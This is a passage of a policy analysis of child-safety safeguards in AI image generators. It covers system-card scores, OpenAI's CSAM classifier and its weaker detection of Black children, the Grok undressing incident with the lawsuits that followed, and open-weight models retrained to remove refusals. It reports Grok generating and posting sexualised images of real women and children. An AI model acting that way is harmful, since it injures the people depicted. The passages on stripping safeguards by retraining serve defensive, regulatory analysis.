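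Scores from different companies would still be hard to compare. OpenAI warns that even its own scores generally aren't comparable across cards unless they appear in the same table, because it changes its policies, prompts and graders. If Anthropic published a score of 0.98 on its own prompts, that wouldn't show that its model was safer than one that scored 0.92 on OpenAI's. Kale and colleagues want standardised assessments partly for this reason and partly so a product deadline can't influence the result. Whoever ran a common test would have to keep rewriting it as offenders adapted.

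### Figures missing from the cards

In its August card, OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers to help keep harmful material, including sexual content involving minors, out of its training data. It doesn't say how much the classifiers found or what share they missed. The training-data section of the GPT-6 Astra card, published a month later, is shorter and mentions only the filtering of personal information, though OpenAI probably still filters for abuse material. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has no section on training data, even though the data largely determines what an image generator can draw.

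Runway names its filtering methods but doesn't report their recall either. Abuse images are so rare in ordinary web data that a random sample would have to be huge to find any that the filters had missed. Measuring how many pictures of nude adults the filter misses would take a smaller sample, is lawful, and is directly relevant to concept fusion.

OpenAI's description of its monitoring suggests a similar gap after release, because its human experts review a conversation only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This rightly limits how many private conversations employees read, but the review can't reveal what the classifiers miss. The results for "Sexual/minors" and Images 2.0 don't include the number of users who got abusive content out of the finished product.

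Developers also publish little evidence of outside checking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, to test whether instructions hidden in outside content such as web pages could hijack the model. But OpenAI names no outside tester for the "Sexual/minors" results, which come from its own prompts and grading. An independent group could repeat the "Sexual/minors" test without handling any abuse images.

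Keeping cards up to date seems to be less of a problem, at least at OpenAI. It revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September and listed the changes at the top, which partly answers the four senators' complaint that companies leave their cards unchanged. One revision added results for two smaller models. GPT-6 Luna had a lower "Sexual/minors" score than its predecessor, though OpenAI says the difference isn't statistically significant. OpenAI published two more cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) in October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. New models arrive so often that each set of results describes ChatGPT for only a month or two.

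## How well do detection tools work?

The refusal scores in system cards mostly describe the model, but a finished product also has tools around it that look for abuse in what users type, upload and get back. Until November 2026, no maker of a CSAM classifier had published a model card for one. OpenAI has now done so, and according to its figures, the tool misses far more abuse images of Black children than of other children.

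### From the prompt to the report

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed child and asks an image generator to sexualise it. OpenAI's filters check the request, then the photograph, then the new picture, and can stop the process at each step.

Each check has its own weakness. Companies can screen prompts against lists of known terms, but these can't catch an innocent-sounding request. Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources and Tools* (2020), a page it keeps adding to, offers a free list of more than 37,000 terms in several languages. Hash matching and classifiers can find abuse images among uploads, but the photograph in this example isn't abusive until the model alters it. The last check may therefore be the only one applied to an abusive image. It has to rely on a classifier, since a newly generated image won't be on any hash list.

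An app maker that builds on someone else's model may have to put these checks together itself, and mistakes are easy to make. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool with a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category covers only text. If a developer submits a picture without text, the tool returns a score of 0 for the category whatever the picture shows, and a careless developer could think the picture had been checked and found safe. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to this tool, and offers a separate CSAM classifier to approved organisations.

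If an app displays a chatbot's reply word by word, the moderation scores arrive only when the reply is complete, so the user may have already read it.

A person should review what a detection tool flags. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends human review of the most severe or highest-confidence flags, along with limits on how quickly an account can send requests. It also recommends giving each user a stable, anonymised identifier. Without one, OpenAI might see that someone is misusing an app but not which user it is, and might have to restrict the whole app.

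The company then decides what to do about the account and whether to report the user to NCMEC. McDowell writes that Runway permanently bans accounts for any violation of its rule against sexual content involving children. OpenAI has recently chosen a more gradual response for some users.

### Two ways to recognise a new abuse image

François and colleagues explained that a tool combining nudity detection with age estimation can miss abuse that a classifier trained on confirmed CSAM would catch, such as images in which the face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity.

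The combined approach also misses any image that either tool misses. Suppose the nudity detector recognises 90% of the relevant images and the age estimator recognises 80% of the children as under 18. If their errors are unrelated, the pair will catch 72%. Age estimates are least useful around the legal boundary, where a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may look the same. Setting the estimator to miss fewer older teenagers will therefore make it flag more lawful pictures of young adults.

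But anyone can lawfully test the two parts separately, using adult nudity and ordinary photographs of children. That makes the approach practical for a company with no hotline partner, although good results on the parts don't guarantee good results on CSAM.

A classifier trained on real abuse images can detect signs unrelated to faces or bare skin. But it depends on which images the hotline has, and hotlines hold what someone has already found and reported. If earlier tools tended to overlook a certain kind of abuse, a new classifier will have fewer examples of it to learn from and may overlook it too.

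### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI (2026) published the model card for its CSAM Image Classifier on 16 November, the day it released the tool. The classifier scores how likely an image is to be CSAM and separately signals whether the material may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

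NCMEC mainly contributed controlled access to data from past cases. Without that data, OpenAI could hardly have trained or tested this kind of classifier.

Companies have labelled only a small fraction of the synthetic files that NCMEC's staff later identified in CyberTipline reports. The tool's signal for AI-generated files could help with this, but its error rate matters as much as the main signal's, because the tool could mark a photograph of a real child as synthetic.

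OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, a free review tool that now works with the classifier. ROOST says classifiers for new CSAM have often been too expensive for small companies, and that thousands of registered providers report little or nothing.

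#### Why test results look better than live results

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on a fixed set of images with known answers, and online, on images that users had uploaded. ROOST notes that OpenAI explains in the card that precision can be very different in the two settings, mostly because abuse images are much rarer among real uploads.

Take an invented classifier that catches 80% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000.

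| | Offline test set | Live uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Images checked | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Abuse images among them | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Abuse images flagged | 4,000 | 800 |
| Harmless images flagged | 5 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 7.4% |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.9% figure, even though more than nine in ten of the flags a customer's reviewers checked would be false alarms. Amazon's scan of its training data had much the same problem because abuse material was rare in the data. OpenAI was right to explain the effect of rarity, because a small company that planned its staffing around a test-set figure would soon be overwhelmed.

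#### What 48% fewer flags means

In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abuse images, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

The second result follows from the first. Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 images and 100 of them are abusive, so its precision is 10%. The new classifier flags 520 and still finds 100, so its precision is 100 ÷ 520, or 19.2%. Reviewers would see 420 harmless pictures instead of 900. Precision rises by the same factor, 1 ÷ 0.52 or about 1.9, whatever the starting figure.

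The ratio doesn't show the actual precision, which could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%. But the new classifier can't have found more than 520 abuse images if it flagged only 520, and the existing tool found about the same number. At least about 48% of the existing tool's flags must therefore have been false alarms. That tool may have been Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using on uploads in 2025.

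We also can't tell from the comparison how many abuse images both tools missed. Finding 100 would be excellent if the uploads contained 110 abuse images, but if they contained 500, each tool would have missed most of them. The tools may also have found partly different images, in which case using both would catch more.

A company with a better classifier can find the same amount of abuse with less work, as in OpenAI's comparison, or do the same work and probably find more. It chooses between these by setting the threshold, the score above which an image gets flagged. Lowering the threshold improves recall but produces more false alarms. A company can easily improve its precision figure by raising the threshold and missing more abuse, so the figure means little without some measure of what the tool found. OpenAI's comparison is fair in this respect because the number of finds stayed about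 the same.

The result is based on images from ChatGPT users, and other services may get different results, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). A school-photo app, for instance, would receive many more ordinary pictures of children than ChatGPT does.

#### What partners found

Three companies that tried the classifier early gave Newsroom America's readers some idea of how it performs elsewhere, but they measured different things.

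fal, which runs image and video models for other businesses, had reviewers check the classifier's high-confidence flags. They confirmed 72% as new CSAM. This is a precision figure, and a good one for such rare material, but it covers only the images the classifier was surest about. Some of the other 28% may also have broken the law or fal's rules, for example if they were copies of known CSAM.

At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That share depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier, since a company might ban everyone whose image a reviewer confirmed or only warn some of them.

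SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This recall figure does not measure the share of photographs that the classifier catches. British law, for example, treats such drawings and animations separately from realistic abuse images.

#### Stated weaknesses

OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children. This weakness matters because they are the least able to tell anyone what is happening to them. OpenAI also hasn't tested the classifier on video, and the IWF found thousands of AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. Companies could run the classifier on individual frames, but there are no published figures on how well that works.

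The classifier's score alone doesn't establish that an image is CSAM, and OpenAI says someone with expertise has to decide.

### The racial gap

The most troubling result comes from the offline evaluation, where the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, put the gap at roughly 23 to 29 percentage points.

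The classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images of Black children, compared with between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 for each of the other groups. An image of a Black child was about 2.5 to four times as likely to go undetected.

Chance is unlikely to explain this unless the test included very few such images. Even with only 100, the margin of error on the 61.3% would be a little under ten percentage points. The test images may still differ from what people upload, and Rodriguez and colleagues say the danger to Black children depends on how realistic the test set is. They also object to using US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance. A test by skin tone might locate the problem more precisely.

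The cause is unknown. The training data may have included too few images of Black children, or the images may have differed in some other way, such as lighting or quality. OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data, so it may not be able to fix this alone. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK police's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

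In the meantime, a lower threshold would probably catch some of the missed images, but it would also give reviewers more false alarms. In its headline comparison, OpenAI used the classifier's improvement to reduce review work. Given the racial gap, I think companies using the tool should consider giving up part of that reduction to catch more images.

Rodriguez and colleagues think OpenAI's publication of the card makes children safer, but they also consider the gap a serious failure of equal protection. They credit OpenAI for revealing the gap and say it should investigate the cause and show improvement. Both judgements seem right. A company concerned only with its reputation would have left out the embarrassing 61.3% figure.

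They aren't entirely detached observers. Three of them, Camille François, Margaret Mitchell and J. Nathan Matias, had called for such cards in April, and François is the founding president of ROOST, whose software OpenAI chose for the launch. But they criticize the gap bluntly, and anyone can check their reasoning against the published figures.

One objection to such cards is that offenders could learn where a detector fails. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a safe system shouldn't depend on hiding them. A company that knows which images its classifier handles poorly can send more of them to reviewers or add a second tool. François and colleagues also say that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't tell how well the tools perform.

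OpenAI's card gives the classifier's results on a test set and compares it with its predecessor on uploads, but does not show how many abusive pictures get past all of OpenAI's checks combined. The last check, on finished images, is also becoming more important because image generators are improving. OpenAI says in its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that the newer generator is more realistic and, without safeguards, could produce more convincing sexual deepfakes.

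### What rival makers publish

Companies can't properly compare OpenAI's classifier with its competitors. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the other makers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether those tools have a smaller or larger racial gap than OpenAI's.

Thorn sells detection tools under the name Safer. Its *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* advertises tools that detect known and new CSAM, grooming and sextortion, and lists Slack, Bluesky and Stability AI among the customers. Thorn also publishes case studies and a yearly impact report. These documents can show that companies use a tool and find abuse with it, but customers also need to know how much abuse the tool misses.

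Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes another classifier, made with Thorn. Hive turns each picture or video into a list of numbers, permanently deletes the original, and then classifies the numbers, so it doesn't store CSAM. The classifier returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of images with that score are abusive. As with any classifier, that share depends on how common abuse is among the images it checks.

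Google's Content Safety API sorts pictures and videos for human review, giving higher priority to those more likely to be CSAM. That helps a company with 5,000 flagged files and three reviewers decide where to start, but the company can't tell from the priorities how many abusive files were never flagged.

*Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) announced in August that Google had a system to identify and tag AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI says its classifier is the first "with broad availability" to have a specific signal for such material. Both claims can be true if Google's system isn't broadly available. Without error rates for both systems, the claims don't show which is better.

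François and colleagues call the reluctance to publish a "tragedy of first movers". The first company to disclose imperfect results looks worse than competitors that have disclosed nothing. OpenAI is now in that position, and a buyer could wrongly conclude from the 61.3% that a rival with no published figure is safer.

A shared test would solve this, and OpenAI calls for one in its card. ROOST has begun independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, who wrote much of Thorn's work on the Safety by Design principles. Her experience is valuable, but Thorn's classifier is one of the obvious tools to test, so the results will be more convincing if someone without ties to a vendor checks them.

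### Do warnings change what users do?

In November, OpenAI also added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. ChatGPT interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the person to specialist help. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and suspends the person's access for 24 hours, though that help remains available. Further violations may lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

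According to AiSeek, the warning also tells users that sexualising children causes harm even when the content is AI-generated. This message makes sense if, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue, some people are drawn to synthetic material because they think it is harmless or legal.

It is less clear who should get a warning instead of a report. OpenAI's child-safety team reports all instances of CSAM, so the warnings are presumably for people who ask about abuse material without uploading or obtaining any. But in April OpenAI asked US states to treat deliberately prompting a model for CSAM as a criminal attempt, even if the model refuses. If the warnings also cover such prompts, OpenAI is giving one-day suspensions for conduct it thinks should be a crime.

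One argument for suspending rather than permanently banning someone who has made one such request is that they may still be open to help. A permanent ban might also only send them to an open-weight model, where nobody would see the next request. But a determined offender could treat the suspension as a warning to be more careful.

There is little published evidence that ChatGPT's warnings work, and they are less than three weeks old. OpenAI took advice from two organisations that work to prevent abuse, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, and from two academics, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan. Scanlan, of the University of Tasmania, independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, so OpenAI has drawn on research, but expert advice doesn't show whether its own warnings work.

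OpenAI could start by publishing how many people receive a warning and how many of them try again after the suspension ends. Even a large drop in repeat attempts would be hard to interpret, because people who stop trying on ChatGPT may have given up or may have moved to another product. Calls to the support services would be a useful second measure, since OpenAI could see whether people who got the warning then asked for help.

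It should also count mistakes. A survivor describing past abuse, or a child asking what to do about a threat, may use many of the same words as an offender, and suspending either of them for 24 hours would be cruel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how AI systems should respond to people who disclose abuse.

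## Who is responsible when safeguards fail or someone else runs the model?

Warnings, suspensions and detection tools protect children only on services where a company chooses to use them. That company may be the model's developer or a customer that has built an app on the model. If the user has downloaded the model, no company monitors its use. Developers have less control in each of these three situations than in the one before, so the case for blaming them changes.

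### When the developer runs the model: Grok

xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use through the social network X. SpaceX now owns both, so one corporate group trained the model, ran the chatbot and hosted the pictures. Grok's tools for generating and editing images opened to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes. People gave Grok photographs of women and children and asked it to undress them, and Grok posted the results on X.

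#### How many pictures Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It estimated that Grok created and posted about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, or about one every 41 seconds (Willis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*). A week or more after CCDH identified them, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children were still visible in posts on X. People could also use a separate web address to open some images that X had marked as removed.

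CCDH's estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute, which is hard to reconcile with other counts. In January, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff cited reports that Grok was making about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute. Part of the difference is that CCDH's figure covers sexualised images in general, and the rate may also have changed from day to day. According to Computer Weekly, the European research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people looked like women.

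*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) changes the original figure of 23,000 by stating that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of CSAM. The figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and a picture can sexualise a child without meeting the legal definition of CSAM. Even if only a tenth of the images met it, Grok would have produced about 2,300 in 11 days.

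None of these studies measured how often Grok refused abusive requests. xAI could calculate that rate from its own records by dividing the number of refusals by the number of such requests. Senators wrote to Elon Musk's companies twice in 2026 and did not ask for this figure either time. In the January letter, they asked X about its policies. Grassley made three requests in his April letter to Musk, all about the quality of xAI's reports to NCMEC.

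#### How the company responded

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, and xAI limited its image tools to paying users. The restriction reduced the number of people who could misuse the tools and left a payment record for those who still had access, but it didn't make the tools themselves safer.

By 15 January, X had said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that Grok would stop "undressing" real people only in places where doing so is illegal, so a woman's protection would depend on local law. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, but a tool that still undresses adults in some countries has to correctly distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in each photograph.

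X announced these measures just over two weeks after the start of the period CCDH studied. If the company could build them that quickly, it could presumably have built them before launch. It is less clear how well they work, and Virginia and Oregon argue that abuse material continues to spread on X.

In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate CSAM in breach of its terms of service. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The lawsuit appears to be the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user*).

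#### What the regulators have done

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). According to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had found by October that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X without proving that the user was an adult. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the duties about what children see so that it could concentrate on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images. This was sensible because the pornography problem had little to do with Grok. Ofcom had not issued provisional findings but hoped to publish another update by the end of the year. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the service blocked in the UK.

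According to the law firm CMS's commentary *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has opened its own investigation.

The European Commission was still investigating in early December under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". The reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Vergnolle argues that this narrow view affected how X assessed and managed the risk of CSAM.

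Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed its new ban on such AI tools before it had enforced its existing law. Her complaint about enforcement is fair, since almost 11 months had passed without a decision. But both Ofcom and the Commission are examining X as a platform where pictures spread. If xAI had offered the same tool as a separate app that showed each picture only to the person who asked for it, the Digital Services Act would have been much harder to apply. The new ban covers the tool itself, though it came into force too late for the pictures Grok made in January.

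#### What the courts have done

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and related companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that the companies left out industry-standard safeguards and advertised a mode designed to produce nudity. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, also says that xAI and X falsely told consumers they were being protected. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). If each of the 23,000 images counted as a wilful violation, the total would be $57.5 million, but Virginia has to prove its own number of violations at trial.

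Unless the law requires disclosure, lawsuits over false safety claims may lead companies to say as little as possible. Prosecutors can quote a safety promise that a company failed to keep, but they have less to use against a company that published nothing.

Private cases are also under way. A group of women are suing xAI in California over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and a judge has let them use pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The court later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action makes the very serious but unproven allegation that xAI uses CSAM made by Grok to train it further (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). A claim at the High Court in London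 also tests whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. None of the rulings reported so far decides whether xAI is liable.

xAI has also gone to court to block a Minnesota law that bans "nudification" technology. In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). xAI isn't alone in its objections. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for Musk or for nudify apps, argues that Minnesota drafted the law too broadly.

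#### Should xAI answer for what its users asked for?

xAI's main defence is that the users are to blame. It told the Associated Press that "attempting to create this material is a serious crime" and that the people who do it should be prosecuted. That is true, and a user who defeats serious safeguards deserves most of the blame for what he makes. In its July lawsuit, xAI says that the man wrote his prompts to do exactly that. But a small number of skilled attackers could hardly account for three million sexualised images in 11 days. On that scale, the likelier explanation is that ordinary requests worked.

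xAI could lawfully have tested whether Grok would undress a consenting adult employee in a photograph. If Grok had done so, xAI would have had good reason to expect it to do the same to a photograph of a 15-year-old. This weakens another argument the company could make, that the American ban on generating CSAM kept it from testing Grok properly.

xAI could also defend itself with the US rule that websites are generally not liable for what their users post, arguing that users really made the pictures and Grok was only their tool. One reply is that Grok drew the pictures and posted them from its own account, whereas an ordinary website does neither.

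A better argument against making developers liable for every abusive output is that no safeguard is perfect, so the rule would punish careful companies along with careless ones, and both might stop offering image editing. Courts and regulators can avoid this by asking whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is roughly the test in the EU's new ban. A company that ran its own model would then be responsible for weak safeguards but not for every failure. xAI would do badly under that test if the states can prove that it left out protections its competitors used.

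### When a customer builds on the model

Many apps have no AI model of their own. They send each user's request to a developer such as OpenAI through an application programming interface (API) and display the response. Three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March allege that Grok powered third-party apps that made sexualised deepfakes, SFist has reported. Their case may help settle how far a developer is responsible for apps that others build on its model.

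OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes customers responsible for ensuring that their users obey the law, including laws against child sexual abuse, and prohibits customers from ever using OpenAI's services to sexualise anyone under 18. This applies even if the customer's product isn't aimed at children.

Most of the rest is advice. OpenAI suggests that customers:

- ban child sexual exploitation in their terms and give users a visible way to report it
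- link every upload to a particular user
- check images and videos with hash matching and a classifier
- register with NCMEC, keep records, and decide in advance who will handle a report
- assess the risks before launch and again whenever they change a high-risk feature

OpenAI describes these steps as a starting point, "not legal advice or a universal standard of care". A standard of care is the level of caution that courts expect from a reasonable company. OpenAI doesn't want a court to treat its checklist as that standard, perhaps because a two-person startup and a large photo-sharing service need different protections. The disclaimer also means a customer can skip most of the list without clearly breaking its agreement with OpenAI.

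#### What each company can see and stop

| | OpenAI | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Can retrain it or add filters | Can use only the controls OpenAI offers |
| Requests to the model | Receives them from all its customers | Handles only those from its own app |
| The rest of the app, such as private messages | Sees nothing | May be able to check it |
| The user's identity | Has at most a code | Often has an email address or payment details |
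| Stopping one user | Needs a code that identifies the user | Can close the account |
| Stopping the whole app | Can cut off access | Can take the app offline |

The code in the table is the anonymised identifier that OpenAI recommends giving each user. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his neighbour's daughter to a birthday-card app that lets people edit pictures, and asks for a sexual version. OpenAI's filters block the request. OpenAI has the photograph and the prompt, but it knows the man only by his code. The card company can match the code to his email address, but may not have kept the prompt.

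Either company could report to NCMEC, but each report would lack something the police need. The guidance recommends that customers keep records and include details such as IP addresses and device IDs. It also only recommends sending the code, so a customer that cares little about abuse may never send it.

The arrangement is also weak when the same man tries five different apps, because each app receives only one attempt. OpenAI receives all five but may not recognise them as his, because each app creates its own codes. It could connect them only if the apps derived the codes from the same email address in the same way, or if something else in the requests linked them.

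#### Who should answer for the customer's users?

The case for blaming the customer is that it designed the product. It decided to combine photo editing with private messaging, for instance, and it knows whether most of its users are teenagers. OpenAI can't inspect every app that uses its models. If the developer were responsible for everything, customers would also have less reason to be careful.

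But many customers are in a poor position to prevent abuse. A small app maker may have no moderators, no partnership with a hotline and no way to retrain the model. OpenAI has moderators and a hotline partnership, can retrain the model, and sees patterns across thousands of apps. It also chooses whom to sell to. If OpenAI keeps serving an app after repeated signs that people are using it to digitally undress children, it can't reasonably cite a contract clause to put the responsibility on the customer.

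That clause has limited force because a contract binds only the companies that agreed to it. OpenAI can use it to cut off a customer or perhaps to recover money, but it doesn't bind prosecutors or a child shown in a fake picture. The company whose name is on the product also has to comply with the EU's ban, whatever it has agreed with its supplier.

I think it is fairest to hold each company responsible for what it can control. The developer should answer for requests that its filters could have recognised and for customers it kept after warnings. The customer should answer for its users' accounts, for reporting them, and for whatever happens in parts of the app that the developer can't see. This works only if customers know which of the developer's safeguards protect their app. A good test result for ChatGPT is of limited use to the card company if some of ChatGPT's filters don't run on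 requests from other apps.

### When anyone can download the model

Most of the safeguards on a hosted image generator disappear once someone runs the model on a private computer. Nobody monitors the account, and the user can leave out the filters, which are usually separate programs. The tendency to refuse is part of the model itself, but a user can undo it with further training. Kale and colleagues describe such training-based safeguards as easily reversed.

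According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models, and so do most of the models that offenders have adapted to produce it. Hosted services can't easily match what open models offer an offender. He can retrain a downloaded model on pictures of a particular child and make as many attempts as he likes, and no company can ban or report him.

Open models probably remain the main source of the worst material, but that conclusion depends on hosted services keeping their safeguards in place. In the Grok case, CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images in 11 days is about five times the 4,586 AI-generated images that the IWF identified in all of 2025. The figures aren't comparable, because the IWF counts only images its analysts have found and judged to be criminal, but they do suggest that a hosted product with weak safeguards can produce many harmful images quickly.

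#### LAION-5B

The best-known case of CSAM in AI training data also involved open models. LAION, a German nonprofit, had published LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than five billion images on the web, with their captions. Developers had trained popular open-weight image generators on parts of it.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries of suspected CSAM in the dataset. He used hash matching and other automated methods to avoid viewing the images. Outside organisations, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped check the results and confirmed 1,008. That is roughly one in six million entries, but it is a minimum, partly because many links no longer worked.

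LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after using lists from the IWF and the Canadian Centre to remove 2,236 links to suspected CSAM. This helped developers who trained new models on the cleaned version, but it didn't change models already trained on the old one or the copies of those models on private computers.

It is unclear how much those images contributed to the models' ability to produce CSAM, since a model can also combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children. But the finding matters even if the images contributed nothing, because the children in them never agreed to help build a commercial product and may be further injured by being used this way. Kale and colleagues recommend that developers ask survivors what they think about filters that remove most but not all of the abuse images.

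LAION-5B also shows how several parties can share responsibility for one model. Someone put the abuse images on the web, LAION included links to them without detecting them, and developers downloaded them without running hash matching, which any of them could have done before training. I would hold the developers more responsible than LAION because they chose to build products from the dataset's images, but LAION could have prevented the problem for all of them by checking the dataset once.

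#### What a developer can still do

The best time to act is before release, because a developer can't recall a model afterwards. The developer can remove CSAM from the training data, along with either adult sexual content or pictures of children. Experiments suggest that this filtering has to be very thorough to work, and someone with open weights can restore a missing concept by retraining the model.

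Researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that survive retraining. Kale and colleagues describe "self-destructing" models, which degrade when someone retrains them for particular tasks. A user might be able to teach such a model a new style of landscape painting but get poor results when trying to teach it to make abuse images. One large obstacle is that the model would have to allow training on ordinary pictures of children or on adult nudity but block the combination, and researchers have barely explored how to do that. Another is that building the defence often requires researchers to train on the task they want to block, which would usually be illegal for CSAM.

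A developer may discover CSAM in its training data only after releasing a model. It can then try to remove what the model learned from that material, which is called unlearning. Quick unlearning methods make the model less likely to produce the forbidden content, but clever prompts can still bring it back. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the images, which may be too expensive, and even then the old version stays in circulation.

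Provenance marks can help investigators, but users of an open model can remove ordinary ones. Kale and colleagues suggest building models that produce much worse pictures if someone retrains them to remove the watermark. They also want marks that show which part of a picture a model has changed. An investigator could then see that only the face in a photograph was synthetic, and that a real child might therefore still be in danger.

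Researchers have also tried to protect the photographs by adding tiny changes that people can't see but that confuse editing software. The Australian Federal Police has worked on this with Monash University. The approach gives families some control, but enlarging a picture may defeat it. It also leaves parents to protect every photograph of their child against software that someone else released.

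#### Hosting platforms

People usually find adapted models on websites where users share them, so these sites have some of the control that the original developer has lost. According to Kale and colleagues, the sites mostly remove harmful models only after someone flags them. Many prohibit models that can produce CSAM, but they enforce the rule unevenly. The worst offenders aren't always hard to find, since researchers have located nudify apps with simple text searches.

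Some sites block models that appear on a list of known harmful ones. This works like hash matching for images, except that the fingerprint is exact, so a very slightly changed copy of a banned model gets through. Compiling the list is also difficult because it can mean visiting hidden websites devoted to child abuse, which carries legal and psychological risks. Researchers are working on fingerprints that survive small changes, but these methods often require knowing which original model the offender started from.

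Original developers know their own models best and could give hosting sites tools for recognising altered versions. Kale and colleagues also want the sites to agree on common rules, since a model that one site removes can reappear on another the same day. They want sites to use descriptions, tags and other clues to find suspicious models, and to hire enough people to handle the number of uploads.

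Regulators may be drawn to hosting sites because there are far fewer of them than offenders. A strict rule might push the worst models onto hidden sites whose operators ignore the law, but I think it would still be worthwhile because a teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate is much less likely to look there.

#### Should the original developer answer for altered copies?

The usual argument against blaming the developer is that someone else committed the crime. That person downloaded the model, removed its safeguards and trained it on abuse images, and the developer didn't know them and couldn't have stopped them. Kale and colleagues propose liability only for people who intentionally build or distribute models for making CSAM or nudifying children, which would leave out nearly every developer of a general-purpose model.

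Developers have known for years that some people will retrain released models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The developer alone decides whether to release the weights and can't take them back, so it is reasonable to judge it by what it did before the release. A developer that never checked its training data for CSAM has been careless, whether or not anyone later misuses the model. If a developer screened its data, separated depictions of children from sexual content, and tested what it lawfully could, it has a good defense when someone else retrains the model.

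Defenders of open models also point out that offenders already have models that can make abuse images, so one more release may change little. This argument is persuasive when the new model is no better than those already available, but less so when it makes more realistic pictures or longer videos. The IWF found far more AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 than in 2024, most likely because better video models had become available.

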